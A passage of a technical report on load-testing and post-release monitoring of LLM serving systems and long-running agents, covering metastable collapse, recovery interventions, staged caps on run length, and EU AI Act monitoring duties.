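| 500 (average) | 8 minutes | 16 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 1,800 (busiest hour) | 17 minutes | 33 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 2,400 (allowing for growth) | 33 minutes | 67 minutes | 133 minutes |

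The marketing email corresponds to the middle column. If it goes out in the busiest hour, the shop should expect about half an hour of slow service even if nothing is wrong.

### What the usual load tests miss

A test at average load never builds the backlog that starts the feedback. A soak test, which holds a steady load for hours, doesn't build that backlog either, even when the load is fairly high. Most of Huang and Liu's servers would have passed a 90-minute soak test, but a five-minute surge at the same base load usually caused a collapse. Soak tests are still worth running because they can reveal leaks.

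A brief peak test builds up the backlog but stops too early to show whether the server recovers. Zhang and Wang compared an unprotected server with one that refused most retries. Clients received replies to 51% to 53% of the calls they sent to the unprotected server during the surge, and 51% to 54% of those they sent to the protected one, so a peak test would have rated the two alike. The unprotected server answered none of the calls sent from two minutes after the surge onwards, while the protected server answered 82% to 85% of them.

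The program that generates the traffic can also hide the failure. Many load tests use a fixed number of simulated users, each of whom waits for a reply before sending the next request. When the server slows down, these users send fewer requests, and the number of open sessions cannot grow. Lu and colleagues used a more realistic setup in which new sessions keep arriving however slow the server is, but each one waits for a reply before making its next call.

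### Pairs, grids and other triggers

Because arrivals are random, a run with a surge may collapse for reasons unrelated to the surge. To account for this, Huang and Liu paired each run that had a surge with one that did not. Both runs began on a freshly started server, and the extra sessions came from a separate random stream, so they did not change the base arrivals. Eleven runs collapsed after a surge, but two of the paired runs without a surge also collapsed. Without those paired runs, a tester would have blamed the surge for all 11 collapses.

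Only pairs with different outcomes give evidence about the surge's effect. If the surge makes no difference, the chance that six such pairs all differ in the same direction is about 3%, so six is the smallest number that gives reasonably strong evidence. A tester should plan a few more than six pairs, since some will have matching outcomes.

Testing one combination of base load and surge size isn't enough either, because a server that survives a surge at noon may fail under the same surge at four o'clock. The length of the surge matters too. SGLang recovered in all four runs where the request rate doubled for two minutes, but stayed degraded in all six runs where it rose to 2.5 times the base rate for five or ten minutes.

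If the shop allows 30 minutes for settling and watches for twice the drain time, one pair of runs for each of the grid's nine combinations takes about 42 hours of operation, and six pairs take about 250. One run per combination is a reasonable first pass, but Zhang and Wang declined to draw a boundary from theirs. The shop should put most of its repeat runs on the combinations whose outcome is in doubt.

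Tests should also include triggers other than surges. A restart empties the cache, and an update to the model can too. Huang and Liu flushed the cache in five runs, and one of them stayed degraded. More sessions had arrived in that run while the cache was rebuilding than in any of the others, so testers should repeat this trigger at busy times. Other triggers to test are the loss of one server, a slow outside tool, and a shift from short sessions to long ones.

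### Deciding in advance what counts as recovery

Service can improve after a surge and then get worse again. In one of Lu and colleagues' runs, the cache recovered only briefly when the surge's last session finished. A tester who counted the first good minute as recovery would have passed that server.

Zhang and Wang set a stricter rule for recovery. They counted a server as recovered once at least 98% of new calls received a complete reply within two minutes, in two consecutive one-minute periods, while its queue was short and not growing. They treated a run that never met this rule as censored.

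Lu and colleagues also distinguished three ways a run can end badly. A run is "recovering" if service is still poor but improving, "overloaded" if it isn't improving although the cache works normally, and "trapped" if it isn't improving and the cache has failed as well. The distinction is useful because an overloaded server needs more capacity or less traffic, whereas a trapped one could handle its normal load if something restored the cache.

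Testers should take the main measurements from the client's side. When clients retried and the server cancelled abandoned work, vLLM's own count of processed text left out between a fifth and two-thirds of the text it had accepted. Testers should also report how many requests never received an answer, because a server can meet the recovery rule even after losing half the requests from the surge.

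### Scoring the answers as well as the speed

An ordinary load test counts a wrong refund as a success if it arrives quickly. Under load, the shop's order database could time out, and the agent may then guess what the customer bought. A refund could also go through but be confirmed late, and the agent may issue it again.

The clearest published effect of load is that good answers arrive too late to use. *Late but Valuable* (2026) sent bursts of eight or 56 requests to a small model on one GPU. In the larger bursts, the model wrote at about half the speed, and when it reasoned before answering, only 1.4% of its answers arrived on time. A throughput test would still have looked excellent, because the server's total output rose from 39 tokens a second with one request to 938 with about 50.

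Load can also change the words of an answer. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size slightly alters the rounding in its calculations, which occasionally makes the model produce a different word. *Detent* (2026) compared three versions of SGLang on 1,319 school mathematics problems, sent eight at a time, 64 at a time or all at once. Only the standard version's answers changed with the load, though a changed answer is not necessarily worse.

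The evidence on safety is mostly reassuring but not precise enough to support strict claims. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) tested whether the other requests in a batch change a model's decision to refuse a harmful one. It found no overall effect, but the test could detect only differences of about 4.7 percentage points or more. The rare changes were more often towards unsafe answers, and they disappeared when the server used calculations that don't depend on the batch. An effect far too small for this test to detect could still push the shop's system over its 0.1% limit for critical failures.

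These experiments concern deadlines and batching. Some products also respond to load by shortening the conversation history or switching to a smaller model, which could do more harm. Dropping old messages might remove a rule the customer stated at the start, and a smaller model may follow the refund policy less reliably. A company whose product does either should measure the effect itself.

The shop can run the same scripted conversations at low load, during the surge and after it, and score all of them against the refund policy. It should run each script at least twice at low load, because a model's answers vary even when the load doesn't change. It should log which model answered, how much of the conversation that model received and which tool calls timed out. About 300 surge conversations without a critical failure would be evidence that the critical failure rate during surges is at most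 1%. About 3,000 would be needed to support the 99.9% claim.

### How often a server collapses without a surge

The twins without a surge also give a rough estimate of how often a server collapses from ordinary variation in traffic. Ten of Huang and Liu's 12 ran for 90 minutes, and the other two collapsed after 25 and 30 minutes. That is two collapses in 955 minutes, or about one every eight hours.

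With only two collapses observed, the 95% interval for the rate runs from one every two hours to one every 66 hours. The chance of a collapse within a day could therefore be from about 31% to almost 100%. To know the rate within about a factor of two, a tester would need to observe around ten collapses, which would take about 80 hours of running if collapses average one every eight hours.

Huang and Liu also report ten 30-minute runs without a surge, all of which stayed healthy. This is good evidence against an immediate overload, but very weak evidence against occasional collapse. The runs total five hours, so if the system collapsed once every eight hours on average, the chance that all ten would stay healthy is exp(−5/8), or about 53%. The load in these runs was slightly higher than in the 12 twins, which should if anything make collapses more frequent.

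The calculation assumes a constant collapse rate from the first minute, but the rate is probably lower at first because a freshly started server has few open sessions. If no collapse is possible in the first 15 minutes, only 775 minutes of the twins' running time count, and the estimate becomes one collapse every six and a half hours. Each 30-minute run then has only 15 minutes in which it could fail, and the chance that all ten finish without a collapse rises to 68%. Long runs are better because they spend a smaller share of their time in this early period.

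### Using models to choose the conditions

A model of the system can show which parts of the grid are worth the expensive runs. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) presents one for retry storms. It describes a server by the number of requests being served or waiting (u) and the number of timed-out requests that clients are about to send again (v). The probability of each possible change depends only on the current u and v.

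In their main example, λ = 9.5 requests arrive each second and the server can complete μ = 10. Clients time out after τ = 9 seconds and retry up to three times, which the model represents by retrying a share α = 3/4 of the requests in v and abandoning the rest. If r is the chance that a request joining the queue will time out, the average changes are

du/dt = λ + αv/τ − μ,

dv/dt = λr − v(1 − αr)/τ.

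The queue grows when v exceeds (μ − λ)τ/α, which is 6 (first equation), and v settles above 6 once r exceeds 1/15 (second equation). The number of requests the server completes in nine seconds varies randomly around 90, so the chance of a timeout reaches 1/15 when about 75 requests are waiting. Beyond that point, retries arrive faster than the server can clear them. This matches Alvaro and colleagues' finding that recovery times rise sharply once the queue can hold more than about 75 requests.

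One simulated surge raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds. A surge of that size adds about ten requests a second to the queue and reaches the danger point in under ten seconds, so a tester looking for the boundary would learn more from surges of five to 15 seconds.

Operators can also use the model to find a remedy. If they cut arrivals to eight requests a second, the queue grows only when v, the number of requests waiting for a retry, is above 24. The model caps v at 20, so the queue should shrink from any state. A simulated server recovered quickly at that rate.

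Since the model averages over individual requests, Alvaro and colleagues adjusted its settings to match short simulations. Mapping the risky conditions then takes milliseconds and estimating recovery times takes minutes to hours, while a single load test can take a day or more to set up and run. They report that this approach cut the time to find and reproduce such failures at a large cloud company from weeks to hours. But they checked the model's predictions against simulations rather than real servers, and the model covers only failures driven by retries.

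*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses Nyx, a small programming language for describing servers, clients and queues. Nyx runs the described system many times after random shocks, records which state follows which, and draws the average direction of change from each state. This takes the system's history into account. A queue of 100 new requests is as long as a queue of 100 repeats of requests already answered, but only the first contains useful work. In the paper's example, serving new requests before retries can prevent the failure.

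Farahbakhsh and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a metastable failure requires a cycle of components that can each push the next away from its normal state. A designer can list such cycles and concentrate the surges on them. Not all of them lead to slow replies. In one incident at a gaming company, the number of active servers kept rising and falling. Testers should therefore also record how many servers are running and what the automatic controls are doing. The researchers call their method a modest first step towards analysing production software.

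Lu and colleagues compared their simulator with real hardware, which gives a better idea of how far to trust a simulator. On a familiar set of tasks, its goodput estimates were within 12% of the measurements for six runs they had not used to tune it. On longer coding tasks, its estimates were within 11% for four of seven scheduling systems, more than 30% too high for two, and 2.6 times too high for the last. In a separate comparison, it predicted that 0.5% of sessions would generate text too slowly, but the measured share was 13.6%.

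A simulator is therefore suitable for deciding which conditions to test, but not for certifying that a condition is safe. Real runs matter most near the predicted boundary, at the load the company intends to approve, and for tasks or software that the simulator has not been tuned to. A few real runs should also cover conditions predicted to be safe, since the simulator's most dangerous errors would otherwise go unnoticed.

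### Testing the way out

A recovery test starts with a system that has already collapsed. Testers apply one intervention at a time, on runs with identical arrivals, and leave some runs alone to check whether the system recovers without help.

Huang and Liu made their server collapse with a four-minute surge and switched on each control six minutes after the surge ended. They counted the server as recovered when the cache supplied at least 80% of the text in every later five-minute period.

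| Intervention | Servers that recovered | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 | none recovered |
| Limit new sessions only | 2 of 8 | 21 to 23 minutes |
| Pause sessions when replies become slow | 5 of 7 | 14 to 25 minutes |
| Pause sessions above a fixed number | 7 of 7 | up to 6 minutes |
| Pause sessions when their text would not fit in the cache | 7 of 7 | under 5 minutes |

The last two look equally good here, but the fixed number depended on how long the sessions were. With a larger model and more varied sessions, a number chosen at a lighter load restored none of three collapsed servers, while the limit based on cache space restored all three. Testers should therefore try an intervention on a different mix of work from the one its designers used to tune it.

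Customers still have to wait after the cache recovers. Sessions that arrived in the 20 minutes after the cache-space limit took effect took a median of 11.6 minutes to finish, compared with 3.8 minutes on a server that had never collapsed. Testers should report both the time until the server works normally and the time until the backlog clears.

Remedies that work separately can also interfere with each other. In Zhang and Wang's experiments, attaching retries to work already in progress restored service. It failed when the server also cancelled work as soon as a client gave up, because the retries then had no work to attach to. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved the problem. Zhang and Wang applied these controls from the start rather than after a collapse, but the result is still a good reason to test the exact combination that will run in production.

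Restarting the server, as many operators would, can itself trigger a collapse. Huang and Liu recommend admitting sessions gradually while the cache rebuilds. None of their three runs with a cache flush and the cache-space limit in force collapsed. But even at the one-in-five collapse rate they saw without a limit, three runs in a row would avoid collapse about half the time. A company that plans to rely on restarts should practise them repeatedly at its busiest load, with customers' requests arriving throughout.

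## Continuing the measurement after release

Pre-release tests leave the rate of rare failures almost unknown, but customers soon use the system far more than testers can. The furniture shop handles 12,000 conversations a day, so it logs the 2,995 it needed for its 99.9% claim in about six hours. About 240 a day last more than half an hour, so it logs 2,995 of these long conversations in under two weeks. In driving, Lin and colleagues describe a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless Waymo miles with human benchmarks.

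Failures after release, however, happen to real customers. If 1% of the shop's long conversations end in a critical failure, about 30 customers will have suffered one by the time the shop has recorded 2,995 such conversations. A company can limit this harm by capping run length and load at first and raising the caps as evidence comes in.

### Raising the caps in stages

If customers want to leave a coding agent running for a day, the company needs two limits on run length at each stage, because runs that stop at hour eight provide no direct evidence about hour nine. The lower limit applies to most customers. The higher one applies to a small trial group, where staff watch the runs closely and can undo the agent's work.

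| Stage | Cap for most customers | Cap for the trial group | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 8 hours | 299 trial runs without a failure from hour 2 to hour 8 |
| 2 | 8 hours | 16 hours | 299 trial runs without a failure from hour 8 to hour 16 |
| 3 | 16 hours | 24 hours | 299 trial runs without a failure from hour 16 to hour 24 |
| 4 | 24 hours | none | none |

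If at least 1% of runs failed in a stretch, the chance of seeing 299 runs in a row without a failure would be less than 5%. A 1% risk in each of three stretches adds up to about 3% for the whole run, so the company should first decide what risk it accepts for a whole run and then divide it among the stretches.

The load should have its own cap, which should apply to open sessions as well as arrivals. If a higher cap on run length raises the average session from 60 to 90 minutes, the number of open sessions rises by half, even if arrivals stay the same. The company could start with a cap at half the number of open sessions at which the server passed its surge tests. It could raise this cap after two weeks in which open sessions returned to their normal number after every peak. Raising the two caps at different times makes it easier to find the cause of any new failures.

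Before release, the company should also write down which events will lower the caps. A critical failure should return everyone to the previous run-length cap until engineers know the cause. A gap in the logs should do the same, because nobody can tell whether the missing runs had failures. If open sessions keep accumulating after a peak, operators should pause some of them and lower the load limit. OpenAI did something similar in 2026 when it paused a long-running model and later restored limited access.

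Restarting the count after each failure without fixing anything gives a bad system repeated chances to pass. A system that fails in 1% of runs has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts.

### Counting only the runs that got far enough

Suppose the company has logged 10,000 runs, and only 300 of them lasted past hour eight. All 300 reached the 12-hour cap without a failure. The 95% upper limit on the risk of failure between hours eight and 12 is then about 3/300, or 1%. Dividing by all 10,000 runs would give 0.03%, which is wrong because the other 9,700 runs had ended by hour eight.

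Even 300 overstates the sample if most of those runs finished at hour nine. If only 75 were still going at the cap, they support a limit of 3.9% for the whole stretch. The company can get a lower limit from the partial runs by assuming that the hazard is constant between hours eight and 12, but the late runs should be used to test that kind of assumption. A monitoring report should therefore show how many runs were still going at each hour, next to the number of failures.

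### Correcting the field records

Users often stop runs that are going badly, so the data miss failures that were about to happen. Suppose 270 of the 300 late runs reach the cap without failing and users stop the other 30. If the users stopped for unrelated reasons, the upper limit on the failure rate is still only 1.1%. If all 30 runs were about to fail, the failure rate is 10%. Analysts should report both figures, then narrow the gap by asking users why they stopped and letting copies of the stopped runs continue in a sandbox.

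Testers can also account for runs that users stop early by giving more weight to similar runs that continue. For example, if users stop half of the runs with repeated tool errors, each remaining run with such errors counts twice, once for itself and once for a stopped run. This works only if the logs contain the warning signs that made users stop.

A system looks better than it is when its failures are detected late or missed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST review based on workshops and 87 papers, reports that the correct answers needed to check a system's output often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. Workshop participants also expected most customers to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Complaints can therefore help a company find failures, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often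 failures occur.

Auditing a random sample of the unflagged runs gives a better estimate of the failure rate than counting flagged failures alone. Suppose automatic monitors flag three failures in 300 late runs. Reviewers then read 100 of the other 297, chosen at random, and find two more. That suggests about six failures among the 297, for a total of nine, or 3% of all late runs instead of the 1% that the monitors flagged.

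If nobody has found any failures but the monitors catch only half of them, the 1% limit becomes 2%. Bajaj classified 53% of public incidents as silent, but the company can't use that figure as the share of failures its monitors miss, because a list of public incidents leaves out failures that nobody discovered. For recent runs, the company can estimate the total number of failures from how long it took to learn of past ones. If it usually learns of 60% of failures within a week, six known failures among week-old runs suggest about ten in total.

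Long runs may also involve easier tasks. Suppose 270 of the 300 late runs cleaned up old code and 30 moved databases, all without a failure. After the cap rises, the company expects half of its long runs to move databases. With only 30 database runs, the upper limit on their failure rate is 9.5%. If only database runs can fail, the failure rate for the new mix could be almost 5%. Analysts should therefore calculate limits for each type of task and weight them by expected use. Better still, the company can choose at random which eligible tasks get the higher cap.

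A single incident can affect many runs at once. An outage that ends 40 runs affects 40 customers, but it is only one piece of evidence about how often outages occur. Pan and colleagues show how much this matters in the California driving records, where they fitted a monthly trend to each company's disengagements per mile. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the decline could easily be due to chance.

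That correction can only estimate how much the counts vary if some runs have failed. If none have, a cautious check is to count groups instead of runs. If the 300 late runs came from 60 customers, and each customer's setup would make either all or none of their runs fail, the upper limit is 4.9% instead of 1%.

### Checking often without false alarms

A company that tests each week's new data at the 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if nothing changes. Retesting all the data collected so far each week produces fewer false alarms, because the tests share data, but the chance of at least one still grows with the number of tests.

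A sequential rule avoids this by setting one standard for all the looks together. The version below is a form of the test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The company chooses an acceptable failure rate, here 1% of late runs, and a rate that it wants to detect, here 3%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each run:

- after a failure, multiply the score by 0.03/0.01, or 3;
- after a clean run, multiply it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.

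The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98, or about 1, so the score has no tendency to rise. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most one in 20, however often anyone checks it. At lower failure rates the chance is smaller.

| Failures so far | The latest failure raises the alarm if the number of clean runs is at most |
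|---|---|
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 68 |
| 5 | 122 |
| 6 | 176 |

The alarm takes roughly 250 runs on average to trigger if the true rate is 3%, and about 40 if it is 10%. The rule is too slow for critical failures, which should lower the cap immediately.

The score reacts slowly when a good system later gets worse. After 500 clean runs it is about 0.000037, and it would take 13 failures in quick succession to reach the threshold of 20. A *cumulative-sum chart* fixes this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The reset invalidates the 5% guarantee, so the company needs a higher threshold. With a threshold of 1,000, false alarms are at least 1,000 runs apart on average, and a jump in the failure rate to 3% takes about 500 runs to detect.

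Both rules assume that runs fail independently. Three runs lost in one outage would multiply the score by 27 and could trigger the first rule on their own, so the company should record each shared incident only once. It should also record a run as clean only after enough time has passed for most failures to be discovered.

### What an update does to the count

Pan and colleagues' rule that evidence expires when the system changes is harder to follow after release, because the company keeps updating the system. Suppose 30 runs a day continue past hour eight. The company needs ten days to collect 299 of these runs, but if it changes the model every week, it never has more than 210 from one version, and the upper limit never falls below 1.4%. It could keep the trial group on one version for longer, or update less often.

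The count must restart for every failure that the change could plausibly affect. If the model is replaced, earlier evidence about forgotten instructions, wrong actions and attempts to get around restrictions no longer applies. Earlier evidence about a memory leak may still apply, but only if the new model sends similar amounts of text and makes similar tool calls. Correcting a spelling mistake on the login page doesn't require restarting any count. Pan and colleagues apply the same principle to systems that retrain themselves on their own experience, treating each retained change as a new version that needs its own checks.

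Some companies will want partial credit for old runs. If 300 clean runs on the old version count for a fifth each, they equal 60 runs, and the company needs only 239 new ones to reach 299. The fraction is a judgement, so the company should also report the result with no credit. Analysts can treat runs in progress during an update as censored for the old version at the time of the update. For the new version, these runs count only from the update onward, and separately from runs that began on the new version, because the old model produced their earlier history.

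An outside supplier may change a model without telling its customers, which Bajaj lists as a form of drift. A company can guard against this by asking for a fixed version and running the same small set of test tasks every day. If the answers shift suddenly, the company has reason to suspect an update and to suspend the count until the supplier explains the shift.

### Decline over calendar time

Vela and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found that the quality of machine-learning models declined over time in 91% of the cases they examined. They trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from areas such as healthcare, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data. The study showed that models can go out of date while their code stays the same. But it tested conventional prediction models without retraining them, so the 91% figure does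 not predict how often language-model agents will degrade.

The newer evidence is more limited, and not all of it shows decline. Pan and colleagues analyzed the driving records from 2017 to 2019 and found that disengagements per mile fell at Cruise and Pony AI and stayed roughly level at Zoox. These trends describe cars that the companies kept changing during testing. Bajaj cites a 2026 study by Pandey in which a deployed system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of its output fell by a factor of 6.5, a change that tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed.

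To separate decline over calendar time from decline within a run, testers need to start fresh runs on different dates and compare their failure rates after the same running time, as in this invented example.

| Month | First hour, calendar decline | Ninth hour, calendar decline | First hour, decline within a run | Ninth hour, decline within a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
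| June | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

If the failure rate depends on both running time and calendar date, the discrete-time model from earlier can estimate the two effects together, with one set of terms for the hour of the run and another for the calendar month. This fails if every run started on the same day, because age and date then increase together. In June, a server that has been up since January is older and also faces newer requests, so separating the two effects requires comparing it with a server freshly started in June.

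A failure rate that rises over calendar time may also reflect changes in the tasks or the measurements. Lin and colleagues warn that California has changed its reporting rules for self-driving cars, which makes periods hard to compare. A new monitor that catches twice as many failures will make an unchanged system look twice as bad. Testers can check for this by applying the new monitor to old logs. They can also keep a copy of January's system and run it on both January's and June's tasks. If the copy does worse on June's tasks, the tasks have changed. If June's system does worse than the copy on identical tasks, an update is the likely cause.

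A long monitoring period does not guarantee that any individual run will be long. tianpan.co's *AI Feature Soak Windows*, a blog post on releasing AI features, recommends observing a feature at full traffic for four to eight weeks, with the previous version ready to be restored. The post gives little evidence for that duration, though it is sensible to cover monthly and seasonal patterns of use. But if every conversation ends within ten minutes, eight weeks of monitoring will not reveal failures that appear only in longer conversations.

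### What official guidance and EU law require

In NIST's review, Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an unresolved question and note that some kinds of decline need longer observation. They do not set a minimum number of runs, a run length or a level of load.

The EU's AI Act makes monitoring after release a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems, but it is no more specific about exposure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the resulting text. Article 72 requires these providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, under a written plan. "Lifetime" means the product's years in use, so a provider could comply with that wording without knowing how many runs lasted more than eight hours.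 The amendment replaced a binding template for the plan with guidance, including a template, that the European Commission must adopt by 2 September 2027.

The duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The furniture shop's agent does not appear to be high-risk.

It is also unclear what the duty requires before the other high-risk rules take effect. According to *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products, including toys and lifts. But the rules that classify those products as high-risk, and the standards the monitoring must check the AI against, do not apply until 2 August 2028. For uses such as hiring and credit, they apply from 2 December 2027.

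Article 73 adds deadlines for reporting serious incidents, generally 15 days after the provider or the customer operating the system becomes aware of one. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for some other incidents. Because these deadlines start from awareness, a failure that nobody detects can go unreported for months. The provider also may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes before informing the authorities. Engineers should therefore save the failed run's complete state before they restart or repair anything. They can also use that state, captured late in a run, in the next round of tests.
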